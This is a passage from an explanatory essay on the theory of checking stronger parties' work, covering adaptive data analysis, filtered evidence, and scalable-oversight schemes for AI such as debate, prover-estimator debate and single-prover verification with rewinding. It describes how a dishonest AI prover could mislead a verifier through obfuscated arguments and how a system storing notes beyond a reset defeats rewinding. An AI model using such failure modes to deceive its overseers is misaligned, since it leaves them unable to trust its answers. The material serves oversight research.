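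Their proof describes an analyst who knows the population exactly and wants to make the agency give a wrong answer. She designs about n² questions using a fingerprinting code, a tool invented for tracing copies of digital content. If the agency answers them accurately, its answers reveal one of its records. She then leaves that record out of her later questions and repeats the process. After nearly n rounds, the agency has only a handful of unrevealed records to rely on, and she can easily find a question that it gets badly wrong.

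The agency could defend itself if it learned about the wider population from the questions. The analyst prevents this by encrypting them, so that the agency can evaluate each question on its own records but not on anyone else's. An agency with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and then, if the records didn't contain too many attributes, answer exponentially many questions. With about n³ attributes per record, even unlimited computing power isn't enough. Hardt and Ullman point out that genetic studies often have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

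An analyst who already knows the population has little reason to ask about it, so these limits may have little bearing on ordinary research. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (Elder, 2016) removes this asymmetry. Nature draws the population from an accurate prior that both sides know, but neither side knows which population was drawn. This makes the difficulty less severe but doesn't remove it. According to *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023), Elder's main result is that methods using only posterior means can't answer more than about n⁴ questions.

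This is consistent with Dawid's argument that a Bayesian who sees all the data needs no correction for how someone chose the question. That argument establishes only that her posterior is correct. A correct posterior can still be wide, so its mean may be far from the truth, and earlier answers can lead an analyst to the questions where this is likely.

With some priors, no such questions exist. *Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis Guarantees from Subgaussianity* (2016) shows that posterior means are as accurate for adaptive questions as for fixed ones if the shared prior is a Dirichlet distribution. This is a standard prior for the proportions of different types in a population. Under it, the posterior standard deviation of any fraction is at most 1/(2√(n + 1)), where n is the number of records, so the bound holds even for the worst question a search could find. For 1,000 records, it is 1.6 percentage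 points.

However, removing the asymmetry doesn't help in general. The 2023 paper proves a limit of about n² for all efficient methods, even when the analyst starts with no advantage. The proof relies on the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible.

### A speaker who recites theorems

A listener who knew the clever arguer's rule needed only a little arithmetic to correct for it. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that the calculation can be impossible in general, even for a listener who can predict the speaker's next sentence. The argument makes four assumptions about her:

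- She gives some probability to the speaker eventually making all the statements in any collection that a computer program could list.
- She believes he is honest. He may leave things out, but if he claims X, she gives X a probability of 1.
- Her probabilities for X and for its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A computer program can calculate her probabilities.

Suppose the speaker recites theorems of arithmetic, and one of the listener's hypotheses is that he will eventually recite every theorem of the standard axioms. This hypothesis predicts his statements well, so after a while she might give it 90%. She then gives any theorem at least a 90% chance that he will eventually recite it. Because she trusts him, she must already believe the theorem with at least 90% probability, even if he hasn't mentioned it and she has no proof. If a statement is refutable, its negation is a theorem,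 so she gives the statement at most 10%. A program that calculated her probabilities could therefore separate all provable statements from all refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so the four assumptions can't all hold.

The argument holds even without perfect trust. If the listener gave each of the speaker's claims a probability of 90%, she would still have to believe every theorem with at least 81% probability. But the argument depends on her believing a statement at least as strongly as she expects to hear it from someone she trusts. Probability theory requires this, but a real listener can predict the speaker well without working out everything he might say later. Her beliefs are then incoherent, but she can correct them as he speaks.

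One commenter objected that the result is really about the limits of updating, rather than honesty or filtering. A listener can't update perfectly on a claim because she can't know why the speaker made it, which might require knowing everything he will ever say. Demski accepted this and said the post was mainly for orthodox Bayesians, and that people who knew the earlier work on the limits of ideal reasoners needed it less. The objection seems right. The post's argument shows that no computable method of updating is perfect for every possible speaker, but it doesn't show how far a dishonest or selective speaker could mislead a listener who settles for an approximation.

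### Checking a stronger party's work

The bettor couldn't factor 39,888,977, but if the stranger told her the factors, she could check them with one multiplication. Many problems, such as finding a good timetable or a mathematical proof, may take enormous effort to solve but little to check. On such problems, an evaluator can safely use a much stronger system by demanding an answer she can check, without having to simulate the system.

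Interactive proofs extend this idea to answers that are too long or complicated to check directly. A verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, while a dishonest prover must have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one, whatever strategy it uses. A result from around 1990 shows that a verifier can use this method to check answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

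*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why the PSPACE result doesn't directly help people supervise AI systems. The result applies to computations with known mathematical rules, while a real task may depend on human judgment or on the contents of the web. Theorists represent such a source as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it works. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, treats each human judgment as an oracle's answer to a yes-or-no question. The proof of the PSPACE result fails for computations that consult an oracle.

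In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, which adds a second prover to argue against the first. Suppose one AI system reports the result of a computation with a million steps, some of which require human judgments, and a second system disputes it. The first states where the computation stood at the halfway point, and the second says which half contains the mistake. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds a human judge checks the one remaining step. The three researchers proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, even with an oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, for inputs of n bits, the questions a judge can decide by reading only on the order of log n bits of the debate are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE.

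Debate requires an honest debater who can find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. He divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. His opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so she knows that one of the ten claims is false. But to say which one, she would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and she can't factor a number this large. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in experiments with debate as well as in theory.

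### What newer debate protocols require

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, still divides her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error, and the debate continues with that claim.

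In the factoring example, Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice doesn't know which range contains it either, so the range she picks probably doesn't, and Bob's estimate for that range is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten smaller ones, he can give each a 1% chance. So Alice gains very little from a flaw that she can't find herself.

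Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average gain from lying small and needs only moderately more computation than she does. How much more depends on how many parts she divides each claim into. With q parts, the computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, which isn't practical, so developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

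An honest Alice can win if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is what the majority found. The majority reverses only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that must all be correct, ρ is 10.

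The smaller ρ is, the fewer debates the developers need. With ten parts per claim and five rounds, they get a useful training signal from about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, compared with 100,000 if the opponent picks claims at random. If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of mistake, and suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims. Their original main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrects it. For debates with cross-examination, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) relies on a similar condition, which limits how sharply the result can depend on the oracle's probabilities.

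The guarantee for training covers only Alice's average accuracy on questions drawn from a fixed distribution. If training succeeds, she answers nearly all of these questions correctly, but someone could search for the ones she gets wrong and choose those.

### Relying on a single prover

Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, so they study a single prover. They consider robust computations, whose results stay the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. They also cover oracles with a special algebraic structure.

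Suppose a conclusion depends on a million human judgments and would stay the same even if 1% of them were wrong. The prover reports all million answers. If the conclusion is false, more than 1% of the answers must be wrong, assuming the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. The verifier can then pick 300 of the questions at random and ask people herself, which gives her at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer. The rest of the protocol checks the questions and the calculation, and prevents the prover from changing his answers once he knows which ones she will check.

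*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier can stop an AI system from adapting its answer to her other questions. If she controls the computer that runs the system, she can save its state, ask one question, and restore the saved state before asking another. This fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the reset doesn't reach. In a test with up to 67 million calls to an image classifier, the verifier needed a median of about 76 calls and had less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. With simple sampling, 76 calls would give that much certainty only if a false result required about 30% of the answers to be wrong.

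Their protocol uses no cryptography, which they consider an advantage because AI systems are increasingly scrutinizing hardness assumptions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* presented an algorithm refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve a standard type of logic puzzle. An AI model discovered the algorithm, and the result has a formal version in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The day before, OpenAI had announced a refutation by its own model and reported a version verified in Lean. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is no faster than trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. A practical algorithm for a problem like this might help an evaluator by exposing the bank's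 rigged products, or hurt her by breaking a proof system she relies on.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) adds another approach, in which the oracle digitally signs its answers. A laboratory could sign its test results, for example, so that the prover can't invent them. This works for any computation with an oracle, but the verifier must trust the signer and rely on a standard cryptographic assumption. The paper also shows that without signatures, neither a single prover nor a debate can in general verify a claim while keeping the underlying data secret.

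### When checking may be no easier

Some such restriction is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. For example, if one line of a million-line program is malicious, a verifier who reads 300 lines at random has a 0.03% chance of finding it. A debate could do better, but only if the honest debater can find the line or, in the newer protocol, if the argument that the program is safe is stable.

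Claims that something doesn't exist are also hard to check. If someone points out a set of rigged products, the buyer can confirm it by counting links, but no one knows a general way to give a short proof that a portfolio contains no such set. The protein engineer can check a protein's score with one measurement, but to confirm that no other protein scores higher, she may have to search as hard as the system that proposed the first one.

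For many important tasks, such as judging whether a policy will turn out well over 50 years, no agreed procedure would give the right answer even with unlimited time. The theorems about debate and single provers all assume that a computation defines the correct answer and that the oracle's answers are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgment among the problems they leave open. If people consistently prefer confident explanations to accurate ones, a debate that works as intended will reward the confident explanation.
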